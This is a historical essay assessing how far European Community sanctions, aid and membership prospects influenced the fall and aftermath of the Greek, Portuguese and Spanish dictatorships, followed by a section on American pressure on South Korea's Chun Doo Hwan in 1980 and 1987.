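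Guirao goes further and calls the suspension the last episode in the rescue of the regime. That summer the Spanish cabinet had refused to ratify a free-trade agreement that would have exposed its manufacturers to European competition. When the Community broke off the talks, Spain kept its protected market and the favourable terms of its 1970 agreement. Moreno Juste, however, says that the Spanish ambassador and a senior Commission official had been quietly preparing an agreement since early 1975, and that the suspension ended that work. If he is right, Spain lost a possible new agreement, but the 1970 one remained in force until the country joined in 1986.

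### What brought each regime down

| Country | The Community's harshest measure | What it left in place | Immediate cause of the fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Freeze on new talks and loans, 1967 | Tariff cuts; arms sales by member states | The Cyprus disaster, July 1974 | About seven years after the freeze |
| Portugal | None comparable to the Greek freeze | Free-trade agreement of July 1972; military aid from member states | Coup by officers tired of the colonial wars, April 1974 | 21 months after the trade agreement |
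| Spain | Suspension of trade talks, October 1975 | Preferential agreement of 1970 | Franco's death, November 1975 | About six weeks after the suspension |

The Greek junta brought about its own fall. On 15 July 1974 it backed a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. The Greek mobilisation was chaotic. Senior commanders did not want to fight Turkey, and on 23 July they turned to civilian politicians. They were reacting to a military emergency, and the Community's seven-year-old freeze on loans and new talks is unlikely to have influenced them much by comparison.

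The freeze might have had an effect earlier by strengthening soft-liners in the regime. The best opportunity for this came in autumn 1973, when the junta's leader, George Papadopoulos, appointed a civilian prime minister and promised elections. He may have liberalised partly to repair relations with Europe, but hard-line officers overthrew him within two months.

Senior Portuguese officers had said publicly that they could not win the wars in Africa and needed a political solution. The Community had not made ending the wars a condition of the 1972 agreement. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez judge that Portugal could not have fought them without military aid, which came largely from two Community members, France and West Germany. Their aid helped Caetano continue the wars that led his officers to overthrow him. An arms embargo might have brought him down sooner, or saved him by forcing an earlier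 retreat from Africa.

European leaders also did not foresee the coup in Portugal. On 24 April 1974 the exiled Socialist Mário Soares told his German colleagues in Bonn that one was imminent. They listened politely but doubted him, because he had made such predictions before. The tanks were in Lisbon the next day. Whatever the Community's members hoped to achieve through trade and contact, they were not planning for the dictatorship to fall soon.

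In Spain, no outside inducement persuaded Franco to leave office. He was already extremely weak when he presided over the cabinet meeting that approved the executions, and he held office until he died. His death came so soon after the suspension that the dates could wrongly suggest a connection.

### Whether exclusion worked slowly

The better argument for the Community's influence is Powell's view that exclusion helped to undermine the ruling coalition around Franco, because some of its members came to see the regime as an obstacle to their own prosperity. Spain's economy depended on Europe. By 1967 more than 80 per cent of its tourists came from the Six, as did much of its foreign investment, and most Spanish emigrants worked there. The cost of staying outside rose when Britain joined in 1973, because up to a quarter of Spain's farm exports had gone to Britain without restriction and now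 faced new tariffs.

Powell also takes up the political scientist Laurence Whitehead's argument that the prospect of Community membership made democracy look safer to property owners, many of whom feared that Franco's death would bring a revolution. Membership promised free movement of capital and legal protection against confiscation, which reassured people who might otherwise have backed the hard-liners. This plausibly answers part of the commitment problem, because a Spanish government could not easily have removed those protections by itself. It reassured property owners more than military officers, however, because the Community could not offer the officers an amnesty.

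Exclusion affected public opinion too. López Gómez (2014) finds that the Community's condemnation of the regime and the opposition's enthusiasm for Europe led Spaniards to associate integration with democracy. The evidence from Greece is less consistent. De Angelis and Karamouzi write that Greeks saw the Community as one of the two organisations that had denounced the colonels, at least symbolically. Powell thinks that the accommodating behaviour of some European states damaged the Community's prestige among many Greeks. These accounts may describe different groups of Greeks, since politicians who favoured membership had good reason to remember the freeze rather than the arms sales.

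Wanting to join Europe did not necessarily mean wanting to be rid of Franco, which is a difficulty for the slow argument. Guirao shows that the officials who opened the Spanish economy in the late 1950s believed the regime needed trade and European integration to survive. Between 1959 and 1974 Spain's economy grew faster than that of any other member of the OECD, a group of richer countries, except Japan. That growth gave many Spaniards a reason to put up with the dictatorship. After 1970 Spanish manufacturers could also sell in the Common Market on excellent terms while tariffs protected them at home, so they had less reason than farmers to resent exclusion.

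Powell and Guirao both think the 1970 agreement was very good for the Spanish economy, but Powell counts this as preparation for democracy and Guirao counts it as support for a dictator. Both could be right, because prosperity may have helped Franco last until his death and also given his heirs a reason to change the system afterwards. In that case, exclusion from membership did nothing to move Franco towards leaving power, though it may have influenced the choices others made after he died. The argument for a slow effect is weaker for Portugal, since the officers who acted in 1974 were thinking mainly about Africa. It is weakest for Greece, where soldiers ran the government and the war over Cyprus came suddenly.

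### What the archives show about motive

Minutes now available to historians show that the member governments argued about the dictators from a mixture of principle and interest. In 1962 French diplomats wanted Spain as a counterweight to Britain, whose application they thought would tie the Community too closely to the United States. In 1975 several governments that condemned the executions also wanted to renegotiate the 1970 agreement, which had turned out to favour Spanish industry. Raymond Aron, the French political commentator, wrote in *Le Monde* that October that national interests explained the Community's response better than morality did, and Moreno Juste largely agrees.

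The best evidence of whether principle or interest decided policy comes from cases where the two conflicted, because the minutes don't show which mattered more when both favoured the same policy. In those cases interest usually prevailed. France and West Germany went on arming the Greek junta, and the Commission refused to cancel the Spanish agreement because member states would have lost trade. The main exception was the Commission's vote, against the wishes of the bank's board, to stop lending to Greece. On the whole, the archival historians are right that the Community was more accommodating than its later accounts suggest. It was still firmer than NATO, which never made its member dictatorships choose between reform and membership.

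There is less evidence about the rulers' own motives, but some of it is fairly direct. Franco and his closest adviser, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, distrusted the Community from the start because they feared closer relations would expose them to political pressure. Their economic ministers had to talk them into the 1962 application. Franco's government was willing to discuss tariffs in exchange for access to Europe, but would not bargain over who ruled Spain. In the later negotiations, according to Guirao, the Spanish side accepted that the regime should evolve, provided that Madrid alone decided how fast and in what direction.

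## Membership as a reward for keeping soldiers out of power, 1974 to 1986

Greece applied to join the Community in June 1975, Portugal in March 1977 and Spain in July 1977. The dictatorships had already fallen, but the applications might still have helped keep soldiers from taking power again, which some officers in all three countries hoped to do.

| Country | End of dictatorship | Most serious military threat afterwards | Application | Entry talks opened | Entry |
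|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | July 1974 | Plot by officers loyal to the junta, February 1975 | 12 June 1975 | July 1976 | January 1981 |
| Portugal | April 1974 | Revolt by radical units, 25 November 1975 | 28 March 1977 | October 1978 | January 1986 |
| Spain | November 1975 | Seizure of parliament, 23 February 1981 | 28 July 1977 | February 1979 | January 1986 |

In Greece and Portugal, the most dangerous moment came before the country applied to join. Spain was the only one of the three where officers moved against an elected government that was negotiating entry. The Community offered Portugal money while officers still governed, so Portugal is the closest test of whether Europe could persuade soldiers to hand over power.

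### Aid to Portugal in 1975

The officers of the Armed Forces Movement disagreed about what should follow the dictatorship. Vasco Gonçalves, the prime minister, worked closely with the Communists. Major Ernesto Melo Antunes, foreign minister for much of 1975, wanted a left-wing government that answered to voters. After a failed right-wing coup in March 1975, the officers set up a Council of the Revolution from their own ranks to supervise the government. They let the country elect a constituent assembly in April, but first made the main parties sign a pact that gave the military final authority. The Socialists won 38 per cent of the vote and the Communists about 12.

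*Underwriting Democracy* (Cunha, 2015), a study based on the Community's archives, describes how Portugal's first provisional government asked in June 1974 for closer trade relations and quick economic help. Portuguese interest cooled as later governments moved left, but on 9 June 1975, with Gonçalves still in office, Portuguese diplomats met to prepare for negotiations on a wider cooperation agreement, according to the Ministério dos Negócios Estrangeiros' *Summary record of the meeting on relations between Portugal and the EEC* (1975).

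The nine member governments disagreed about how to respond. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, opposed any aid because Portugal might become Communist, while West Germany was already funding moderate politicians there. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, thought Portugal was lost and wanted to isolate it (Karamouzi 2017, *The only game in town*). His ambassador in Lisbon preferred to help the moderates. In June Christopher Soames, the commissioner for external relations, called for immediate and substantial aid.

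At their Brussels summit on 16 and 17 July, the Community's heads of government offered to discuss closer economic and financial cooperation with Portugal, but added that the Community "can only support a pluralist democracy" (European Council, 1975). In August a British Labour MP asked why Portugal had to be democratic to get aid when Britain already helped undemocratic governments elsewhere. The foreign secretary, James Callaghan, replied that he knew of no dictatorship in Europe that received financial aid of this sort (Hansard, 1975). His wording was careful, because the Community had given Franco tariff concessions, which were not financial aid.

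The condition was public and came before the reward, but it was very loose. The heads of government did not say what would count as a pluralist democracy, and in practice the Nine waited to see who would govern. Portugal had already held a free election, and in June the Armed Forces Movement had reaffirmed its commitment to pluralism, which British ministers, according to Hansard, strongly welcomed. The Spectator's *Brussels letter* expressed doubt that the tough line would work.

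Moderate officers turned much of the army against Gonçalves, and he lost office in September. The Socialists gained ground in the government that followed. On 7 October the Community's foreign ministers discussed their offer with Melo Antunes and agreed to exceptional aid. They asked the European Investment Bank to lend Portugal 150 million units of account, the Community's accounting currency, with a 3 per cent interest rebate paid for by the member states. On 25 November radical paratroopers seized several air bases. Officers loyal to the government put down the revolt, and the far left lost its hold on the army.

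The Nine therefore made their promise before 25 November, but Portugal got the money later. On 30 March 1976 the bank and the Portuguese government were still discussing how to use it (Hansard, 1976). The gift was also modest, because Portugal had to repay the loans and kept only the rebate, worth at most about 4.5 million units of account a year once Portugal had drawn all the money. Britain expected its share of the rebate to cost £2.3 million. A second package allowed up to 200 million more in loans over five years (CVCE, 2006). It had still not come into force in December 1978, the year a group of countries provided $750 million to support Portugal's balance of payments (Hansard, 1978).

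The promise of European aid could influence Portuguese officers before any money arrived. Melo Antunes could tell them that Europe would help a government without Gonçalves, and they had reason to believe him because the Nine had held back while Gonçalves was in power. Cunha counts Portugal among the first countries where the Community used aid and the prospect of membership to encourage further democratisation, which is a fair description of the Community's aim.

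The Community's files are weak evidence of why Portuguese officers acted as they did. The officers had pressing reasons at home to turn against Gonçalves. The Socialists had left his government in July, crowds in the north were attacking Communist offices, and discipline in the barracks was breaking down. Minutes of a meeting where an officer used the European offer as an argument would be far better evidence than anything written in Brussels. Without such minutes, it is reasonable to think that the offer strengthened the moderate officers' case, but not that it decided the outcome.

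European governments and parties also helped Portuguese civilians directly. Mário Soares and his fellow exiles had founded the Socialist Party in West Germany in 1973, and the German Social Democrats and their Friedrich Ebert Foundation gave it money, training and equipment. This aid was not an inducement to the officers, because it did not depend on what they did. But it may have influenced them, since moderates who wanted to hand over power needed a civilian party strong enough to take it.

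### The officers' council and Portugal's application

The Portuguese officers left the cabinet in 1976 on terms they had negotiated. A second pact with the parties, signed that February, provided for the new constitution to keep the Council of the Revolution for a transitional period. The Council could block laws as unconstitutional and make the rules for the armed forces. General António Ramalho Eanes, who had directed the operations against the revolt of 25 November, won the presidential election in June. These arrangements eased the officers' commitment problem in a way that European loans could not, because for some years no civilian government could change the armed forces without the officers' consent.

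In 1982 the governing centre-right parties and the Socialists amended the constitution to abolish the Council, an unelected committee of officers with a veto over legislation. Portugal was then negotiating its entry to the Community, and the Council was awkward for a future member. But the timing is weak evidence that the Community brought about the Council's removal, because the pact of 1976 had already made the Council temporary and the parliament elected in 1980 was the first that could revise the constitution. The Community had also opened entry talks in October 1978, when the Council still had all its powers.

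Cunha reports no demand for the Council's abolition, though this account of the relationship ends at about that point. A Community document from 1980 or 1981 that made abolition a condition of entry would be the best evidence of European influence on the military anywhere in southern Europe. Without one, the most likely explanation is that membership gave the civilian parties another argument for abolishing the Council, which they already meant to do.

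Soares, who became prime minister in July 1976, toured the member states' capitals before applying for membership in March 1977. His best argument was that Portugal might otherwise become Communist. Cunha, drawing on the political scientist Loukas Tsoukalis, notes that Portugal's negotiators got their strength from the country's economic weakness and from the threat that it might turn elsewhere. This leverage was not enough to get Portugal in quickly, and the negotiations lasted almost seven years.

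### Greece and the Commission's Opinion

Konstantinos Karamanlis moved faster. By the end of 1974 his government had legalised the Communist Party, held a free election and let voters decide against the monarchy in a referendum. The application letter from Karamanlis (1975), in *Greece's application for accession to the EEC*, is dated 12 June 1975, immediately after Greece's new constitution came into force. On 24 June the Council of Ministers asked the Commission for its opinion, so the accounts that date the application to July cannot be right.

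Historians weigh Karamanlis's motives differently. Karamouzi describes the application as a lasting measure to protect the new democratic institutions, modernise the economy and keep Greece in the West. Chalkos (2024), in *The international dimensions of the Metapolitefsi, 1974–1976* (the Greek name for the change of regime), puts more emphasis on Turkey. In September 1976 Karamanlis told his cabinet that once Greece was a province of a united Europe, nobody could think of attacking it. He also wanted to end Greece's reliance on great-power protectors, who had interfered in its politics for generations.

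Chalkos's argument suggests that membership could have restrained Greek soldiers without offering them anything. Western diplomats feared that a humiliating settlement over Cyprus, or a new crisis with Turkey, might bring back authoritarian rule. If membership made such a crisis less likely, it would also make a coup less likely. But Greece had to get through the most dangerous years before it could join, and the application gave officers who had served the colonels no reason to feel safer. Karamanlis dealt with the officers by other means. His government arrested plotters in February 1975. That summer the courts tried the leaders of the junta and sentenced three of them to death, and the government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment.

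The European Commission almost upset Karamanlis's plan. Its *Commission Opinion on Greek application for membership of the European Communities*, dated 29 January 1976, recommended a clear yes and the opening of negotiations, but also a waiting period before Greece took on the obligations of membership. Karamouzi gives the length of the proposed wait as ten years and Chalkos as seven, while the Commission said in its published conclusions only that the period would have to be limited. More than a third of Greek workers were in farming, against about 9 per cent in the Community, and each produced only about 40 per cent of the Community average. The Commission put the net cost of Greek membership at roughly 300 million units of account a year. It was also anxious not to become a party to Greece's disputes with Turkey, which had its own association agreement and the same promise of eventual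 membership.

Part of the difficulty facing Greece's new democratic government came from the Community's own sanctions against the colonels. The freeze of 1967 had stopped work on aligning Greek farming with the common agricultural policy, and the Commission now listed the lost time among the reasons why membership would be hard.

Karamanlis was furious and warned the Community's ambassadors that the far left would exploit the Commission's Opinion and that it could cast doubt on Greece's place in the West. The ministers met on 9 February, less than two weeks after the Commission reported. According to Hansard, Callaghan told Parliament that they had unanimously backed full membership. Karamouzi calls this rejection of the Commission's advice unprecedented in the history of enlargement.

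The ministers had little doubt about the economic problems, but they feared the effects of a rebuff. Greece had pulled out of NATO's military command in August 1974 in protest at the alliance's failure to stop Turkey, and anti-American feeling was strong. The French embassy in Athens worried that Greeks would feel betrayed by America and let down by Europe, and decide they might as well try the East. Similar fears about Portugal, Spain and Italy made the stakes look higher. In Chalkos's reading of the archives, Western governments cared about Greek democracy mainly because they expected it to make Greece stable and keep it on their side.

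The Nine wanted Greece to join so much that they could hardly threaten to exclude an elected government over inefficient farms. A threat to exclude a new junta was more credible, because the Community had frozen Greece's association after the 1967 coup and another coup would have removed the main justification for paying the costs of Greek entry. Greek officers could reasonably have expected a coup to end the negotiations, though they may not have cared.

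Greece's entry also changed what conservatives had to fear from an election. Andreas Papandreou's Panhellenic Socialist Movement, which had opposed membership, won power in October 1981, nine months after Greece joined. Papandreou demanded better terms but kept Greece in the Community, and the army did not intervene. Membership may have reassured officers who distrusted him, though the disgrace of the last military government probably did more to keep them out of politics.

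### The Declaration on Democracy

The Community put its democratic condition in writing only in April 1978, while all three applications were pending. Meeting in Copenhagen on 7 and 8 April, the heads of government declared that respect for representative democracy and human rights in each member state was an essential element of membership, according to the summary of the European Council (1978) declaration. They added that these principles implied "a political system of pluralist democracy", with free expression of opinion and procedures to protect human rights, in a passage reproduced by the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies.

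Franco's ministers could hope that the Community would make an exception for Spain, but an officer plotting a coup in 1979 had much less reason to hope for one. The declaration also covered existing members, so soldiers who waited until their country had joined before seizing power would now, in principle, be violating a condition of its membership. The European Commission repeated the rule when it approved Greek entry in its *Commission Opinion on the application for accession to the European Communities* (1979).

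The declaration was a political statement, however, not a treaty article, and the Community had no procedure for suspending or expelling a member that broke it. The Community could delay an applicant's entry, but it was unclear what would happen to an existing member. In the terms of the external incentives model, the declaration made the condition clearer but did not settle the penalty. It also did not specify how much power officers could keep, which would have been the practical question in Lisbon.

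### Spain and the coup attempt of 1981

The Community relaxed its pressure on Spain before Spain had changed much. According to Moreno Juste, the suspension of trade talks ended in January 1976, two months after Franco's death, when Franco's last prime minister was still in office. Adolfo Suárez applied for membership on 28 July 1977, six weeks after the first free election, with the support of all the main parties. Moreno Juste observes that becoming a democracy allowed Spain to start negotiating but did not entitle it to a quick result. The Community made the same demands of Spain as of any other European applicant.

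France then slowed the process. On 5 June 1980 Giscard d'Estaing told French farm leaders that the Community should finish absorbing its earlier enlargement before admitting anyone else. He faced an election the following spring, and French farmers feared competition from Spanish fruit, vegetables and wine. The Spanish government could no longer tell its critics at home that entry was close.

Less than nine months later, on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led some 200 Civil Guards into the lower house of parliament during the vote on making Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. A third conspirator, General Alfonso Armada, had once been the king's secretary and hoped to head an emergency government. King Juan Carlos ordered the regional commanders to uphold the constitution and announced this on television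 shortly after one in the morning. Tejero surrendered around midday.

The French delay could have made officers think that a coup would put less at risk. Under the external incentives model, officers are less restrained when entry seems remote, and the timing fits. But the plotters were angry mainly about the Basque militants who were killing soldiers and policemen, self-government for the regions, and the legalisation of the Communist Party in 1977. The Community could do nothing for them on these issues. Tejero had already planned a coup in November 1978, before entry talks opened, and other officers prepared one for October 1982. Spanish newspapers reported years later that extremists had planned and then abandoned a bomb attack on a military parade in June 1985, the month Spain signed its accession treaty. If those reports are accurate, even a firm date for entry did not deter the most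 determined officers, although by then they had few allies left.

The commanders who stayed loyal, or at least stayed in barracks, mattered more than the plotters. Many of them had made their careers under Franco and disliked the new democracy. They obeyed the king because he was their commander-in-chief and Franco's chosen heir. His broadcast appealed to the Crown, the constitution and the unity of the country, and did not mention Europe. Any commander who thought about accession that night probably gave it less weight than the risk of disobeying the king or fighting other Spanish units.

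The prospect of accession may have mattered more to the king. A successful coup would have ended the entry talks and left his monarchy isolated. He also knew that his brother-in-law, King Constantine of Greece, had lost his throne after first accepting the colonels' coup of 1967. The Greek example alone gave him a strong reason to resist, so it is hard to know how much the prospect of accession added.

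The attempted coup was over in less than a day, so the Community's governments had no time to threaten or promise anything. At their summit in Maastricht in March, they welcomed the conduct of the king, government and people of Spain, and said it had strengthened the institutions that would allow the country to join. But they did not speed up the negotiations, and Spain entered almost five years after the coup attempt. Even if the governments believed that membership was urgently needed to protect Spanish democracy, they did not act on that belief when their own farmers and fishermen stood to lose.

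NATO had more to offer Spanish officers personally, including joint exercises, foreign postings, modern equipment and a military task outside their own country. Calvo-Sotelo announced a few days before the attempted coup that he would seek membership, and Spain joined in May 1982. But exclusion from NATO was hard to take seriously as a penalty for taking power, because the alliance had kept Portugal and Greece as members under their dictatorships. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, called the coup attempt an internal Spanish affair while Tejero was still holding parliament.

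Spanish soldiers gave civilian governments much less trouble in the later 1980s. NATO and the Community may both have contributed, but so did the courts' long prison sentences for the coup's leaders and the Socialist government's reforms of the armed forces after 1982. These changes came so close together that historians cannot separate their effects by studying Spain alone.

### Who received the reward

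The argument that membership secured democracy is strongest when applied to civilians. Their governments won a say in Europe's decisions, firms gained markets, farmers could look forward to subsidies, and Soares, Karamanlis and Suárez each had a national project that could appeal to voters well beyond their own parties. Officers as such gained very little, and the Greek colonels in prison did not benefit when Greece joined.

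But soldiers need civilian help to govern, and the prospect of EC membership may have made that help harder to find. Landowners, bankers and monarchist politicians supported the generals who rebelled in Spain in 1936, whereas no major party or employers' organisation publicly backed Tejero in 1981. By then Spanish businesses had spent years preparing for the Common Market, and a military government would have put entry at risk. The prospect of membership could therefore have made a coup less likely to succeed even if no officer considered it. The argument is plausible but hard to prove, because the same civilians had other reasons for caution, including the memory of the civil war and the prosperity they had enjoyed since the 1960s.

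According to Cunha, the political scientist Robert Fishman holds that the Community did not create the southern European democracies. The events of the dangerous years support him. Disaster over Cyprus discredited the Greek army, Portuguese officers defeated other Portuguese officers, and Spanish commanders obeyed their king. There is no good evidence from any of the three countries that a soldier commanding troops changed sides because of the Community's promises or threats. The closest case is Melo Antunes, an officer in government who negotiated directly for European aid. But he had favoured a democratic outcome before the Nine made their offer, so it strengthened his position and did not need to change his mind.

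On this evidence, the Community was more than marginal. The condition it set in July 1975 gave Portuguese moderates an argument to use during a struggle for control of the army. Karamanlis thought the prospect of membership important enough to risk a public quarrel over a few years' delay. He and Soares had good reason to exaggerate Europe's importance when they were asking for entry, but both also used much of their political influence to get it. For them and the parties that supported them, membership was a reason to protect an exit from power that soldiers had already begun or been forced into. People in each country still had to defeat, command, bargain with or prosecute the officers themselves.

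## American pressure on South Korea, 1980 to 1987

Chun Doo Hwan took power in 1980 over American objections, even though South Korea depended on American troops. In June 1987 he seems to have dropped a plan for martial law a few hours after the American ambassador warned him against it. Anyone who credits American pressure for the 1987 decision has to explain why it failed in 1980.

### Chun's takeover

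Chun seized control of the army on 12 December 1979, less than seven weeks after Park's assassination. On 17 May 1980 the authorities declared martial law throughout the country. When soldiers then attacked protesters in Kwangju, the city's residents rose against them. The soldiers killed at least a couple of hundred people. Chun made himself president that summer.

William Gleysteen, then the American ambassador, calls Chun's takeover a "phased coup d'état" in his memoir, published by Brookings, and admits that Washington grudgingly adapted to it. In the first months after Park's death, American officials had pushed the interim civilian government to reform, but the civilians did not control the army. Once Chun did, American officials judged sanctions too dangerous, because military sanctions might tempt North Korea to attack and economic ones would hurt the whole population. No large group,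 except perhaps some of the students, seemed ready to challenge Chun directly. President Carter was also preoccupied with the crisis in Iran and wanted stability among his allies.

Gleysteen acknowledges that he is not a disinterested observer, and he would change little about the decisions he helped make. His argument against military sanctions is still good, but it is less convincing as an argument against other forms of pressure. Chun badly wanted recognition from an American president, and Washington could have withheld it without moving any troops.

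On 30 June 1980, about a month after the killings in Kwangju, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Gleysteen to see Chun again. *BOX 2, FILE 7 (1979-1980)* (2020), a list of declassified cables, quotes the instruction. Gleysteen was to emphasise that "while our security commitment to the ROK is firm", Chun and his group were abusing it in ways that would undermine South Korea's stability. He was also to reaffirm the commitment "forcefully". The complaint gave Chun little reason to change course, because he could expect American protection to continue whatever he did.

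### The bargain over Kim Dae-jung's life

Chun's regime had convicted Kim Dae-jung, the country's best-known dissident, of sedition and sentenced him to death. Carter's officials tried to save him but had little to bargain with. After Ronald Reagan won the presidential election in November 1980, Chun began pressing for an official invitation to Washington. Richard Allen, Reagan's incoming national security adviser, had taken a personal interest in Kim's fate and saw that he could use the invitation to bargain for Kim's life.

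According to the National Security Archive (2010), Allen negotiated until 2 January 1981 with General Chung Ho Yong, the commander of the special forces, who had played a part in the Kwangju killings. They agreed that Chun would spare Kim's life and that Reagan would receive Chun and make a new start in relations. Later that month Chun commuted Kim's death sentence, as agreed, and also lifted martial law. Kim remained a prisoner until December 1982, although the Archive mistakenly dates his release to January 1981.

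This is one of the clearest cases of a successful inducement in the South Korean record. The condition was specific, the reward was due within weeks, and Chun personally wanted it and could get it from no one else. But Chun gave up little by making the concession, just as Franco gave up little by sparing six Basque militants in 1970. Allen's success does not mean that he could have obtained an election with the same invitation.

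Chun received much in return. Before the meeting on 2 February, Allen told Reagan in a memorandum that it would legitimise Chun's leadership as no other event could. Reagan then assured Chun that he would not withdraw any troops, and promised to work for more military aid, including the sale of F-16 fighters. "I take your words as a gift," Chun replied. His advisers also wanted the joint communiqué to endorse what he had done to restore order at home, but Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the invitation "spoke louder than words". Chun's opponents also saw the invitation as a sign of American support, and many came to distrust the United States deeply.

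### Holding Chun to his promise

Chun's promise to serve a single term let American diplomats press him to leave while appearing to compliment him. Reagan raised the question of a peaceful succession with him as early as 1983, according to Adesnik and McFaul's *Engaging Autocratic Allies to Promote Democracy* (2006), a study of American diplomacy towards friendly dictators. When Chun visited the White House in April 1985, Reagan publicly praised the promise. The Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Accents the Positive, Praises S. Korea for Political Relaxation* likened this to the psychologists' technique of "positive reinforcement".

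Chun's promise to leave office did not settle who would choose the next president. Under his constitution, an electoral college did so, and the government could easily control it. The opposition demanded a direct vote. *Confronting Political Change in South Korea* (Plunk 1987) explains that the government instead proposed a parliamentary system in which the legislature would choose a prime minister. Chun had already arranged the distribution of seats so that his party kept its majority in 1985, even though almost two-thirds of voters chose other parties. Under either the electoral college or the parliamentary system, he could have retired on time and handed power to another general, leaving the military in power.

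American diplomacy became more active when Gaston Sigur took over East Asian policy at the State Department and James Lilley became ambassador in Seoul. Lilley's predecessor had been close to Chun and avoided the opposition. Lilley let people know that the opposition's two leaders, Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam, were friends of the embassy.

On 6 February 1987 Sigur made a speech in New York that people in Seoul read carefully. A retrospective in Asia Times (2020), based partly on an oral history by Korean and American participants, describes it as setting a red line: Chun had to keep his promise to step down, and voters had to choose his successor democratically. But Sigur named no penalty for crossing that line, and he also said of Chun that "history will praise his service to the nation".

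Chun was largely unmoved, and on 13 April he halted the talks on the constitution and announced that the electoral college would choose the next president. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plan to Coax S. Korea to Democracy Shattered* (1987) reported that this left the Reagan administration without a fallback, and that American officials still regarded any peaceful transfer of power as an important step forward.

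The administration's next message was mild. On 7 May Reagan received the South Korean defence minister, Lee Ki Baek, for a courtesy call scheduled to last ten minutes. According to a planning paper in the Reagan Library's *Korea (05/01/1987 - 05/31/1987)*, a folder from the files of the White House aide James Kelly, Reagan was to reaffirm the defence commitment, and the call would give the Americans a chance to stress the importance of a peaceful political transition. In his letter of thanks, Lee mentioned the defence commitment but not the transition. The letter is weak evidence of what he took from the meeting, but it suggests that reassurance could easily obscure a warning when the two came together.

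### The letter and the cancelled broadcast

On 10 June, 7,260 of the ruling party's 7,309 delegates voted to nominate Roh Tae Woo for president. Protests broke out across the country within hours. Students had demonstrated every spring since Kwangju, and the public had usually lost patience with them after a few days. This time office workers, trade unionists and the Catholic Church joined in, and the police could not clear the streets.

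Thomas Dunlop, the embassy's political counsellor, described the following days in a 1996 oral history interview for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). He was in charge of the embassy on the night of 17 June, when Washington told him that a letter from Reagan to Chun was on its way. Lilley was travelling outside Seoul, so Dunlop requested an appointment for him for the following afternoon.

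The next morning a Foreign Ministry official told Dunlop that Chun would not receive the ambassador and that the embassy could mail the letter. Dunlop lost his temper and demanded to know who had made that decision. About an hour later, after Lilley had returned, the foreign minister telephoned to offer an appointment on Friday 19 June.

Serious rioting took place that Thursday night. In the port city of Pusan, the police chief told the American consul that his men were exhausted and that he had asked Seoul for soldiers. Dunlop learned later that Chun had decided on martial law late that night or early on Friday and had told his prime minister to prepare an announcement. At about noon, the radio announced that the prime minister would address the nation at midnight.

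Lilley saw Chun at two o'clock, with no other American in the room. According to Dunlop, Reagan wrote in the letter that the alliance would come under severe strain if the political process broke down and Chun cancelled the election. Asia Times quotes a gentler passage, in which Reagan tied the American commitment to sound democratic institutions "in the interest of long-term stability". Lilley was blunter in person. He asked about the midnight speech and said martial law would be a disaster for South Korea and its relations with the United States. Chun, who usually dominated such conversations, mostly listened.

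Lilley was back at the embassy by 4.40. About an hour or two later, the radio announced that the prime minister's speech was off.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Dunlop had an obvious interest in this story, which he said might have been the one moment of historical significance in his career, but he did not claim that Washington had turned events around. Several people, including some of Chun's top military leaders, were telling Chun the same thing as Lilley. Dunlop's best estimate was that most of the pressures on Chun, including the American one, pushed him to reverse his decision and together were more than he could withstand. I would trust a witness more for playing down his own part like this. Adesnik and McFaul likewise write that Chun pulled back only "partly" because of the visit.

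The claim that Chun had really decided to impose martial law is less certain. The embassy had no good intelligence about it at the time, and Dunlop did not say who later told him. Chun might have announced the midnight speech partly to frighten his opponents. The order of events on 19 June is consistent with an effective American warning, but also with his generals refusing to cooperate that afternoon.

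Lilley described the meeting in his memoir, *China Hands* (2004), but this cannot confirm Dunlop's version, because Dunlop got it from Lilley. Chae-Jin Lee's *In Pursuit of Democratization and Engagement* (2020) adds that Yu Myung Hwan, a South Korean Foreign Ministry official, obtained a copy of the letter from the embassy on the evening of Thursday 18 June and sent a summary to the presidential palace before Lilley arrived. If Chun read the summary that night, he knew what Reagan thought when he ordered the broadcast, and something else changed his mind on Friday, perhaps Lilley's plainer language or the generals' advice. If he read it only on Friday, the letter itself may have mattered more.

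Chun and Roh gave conflicting accounts of who decided to accept a direct election. In his 2017 memoirs, Chun claims that he forced a reluctant Roh to accept it. Roh told Lee in August 1987 that the decision had been his own. Each man had a reputation to protect, and neither had much reason to share the credit with a foreign government. How much the letter could have achieved depends partly on who made the decision. If Chun did, Lilley had spoken to the person who made the concession. If Roh did, American pressure on Chun may have helped to rule out using the army, but Roh chose what to do instead.

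The American files are incomplete. When archivists processed Kelly's papers in January 2010, they withheld these documents, among others, because nobody had yet reviewed them for declassification:

| Withheld document | Date in 1987 | Pages | What it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun's letter to Reagan | 22 April | 6 | How Chun justified halting the constitutional talks |
| State Department memo on a letter to Chun | 3 June | 1 | Why officials were planning a letter before the June protests |
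| Kelly's memo on a letter to Chun | 11 June | 1 | Whether the protests had changed its purpose |
| Reagan's letter to Chun | 18 June | 2 | The exact warning |
| Cable from the Seoul embassy | 19 June | 8 | Possibly Lilley's own report of the meeting |
| Chun's letter to Reagan | 2 July | 4 | How Chun explained his decision to Reagan |

The gap is smaller than the table suggests, because a collection of documents published in 2017 prints Reagan's letter, according to Lee. The Reagan Library's *Korea (06/01/1987 - 06/14/1987)* lists the early memos in the same folder as a copy of Chun's April letter. Reagan's letter may therefore have begun as an ordinary reply that officials turned into a warning as the crisis grew. Chun's letter of 2 July, listed in the Reagan Library's *Korea (07/28/1987 - 07/29/1987)*, would be more useful than any of the American papers, although he would have written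 it to please Reagan.

### Generals, crowds and the Olympics

Chun had good reason to doubt that the army would obey him. Lynn Turk, then a diplomat at the embassy, told Asia Times that after Kwangju the military had let Chun know it would not do such a thing to its own citizens again. The regime had built up a huge riot police force for that reason. In June 1987 crowds overwhelmed the police in Seoul. Reinforcements came from other cities, leaving those cities exposed, and were overwhelmed too. Chun thought it too risky to use units full of conscripts, and the special forces did not want to do crowd control. Adesnik and McFaul also report that younger colonels and generals were hesitant.

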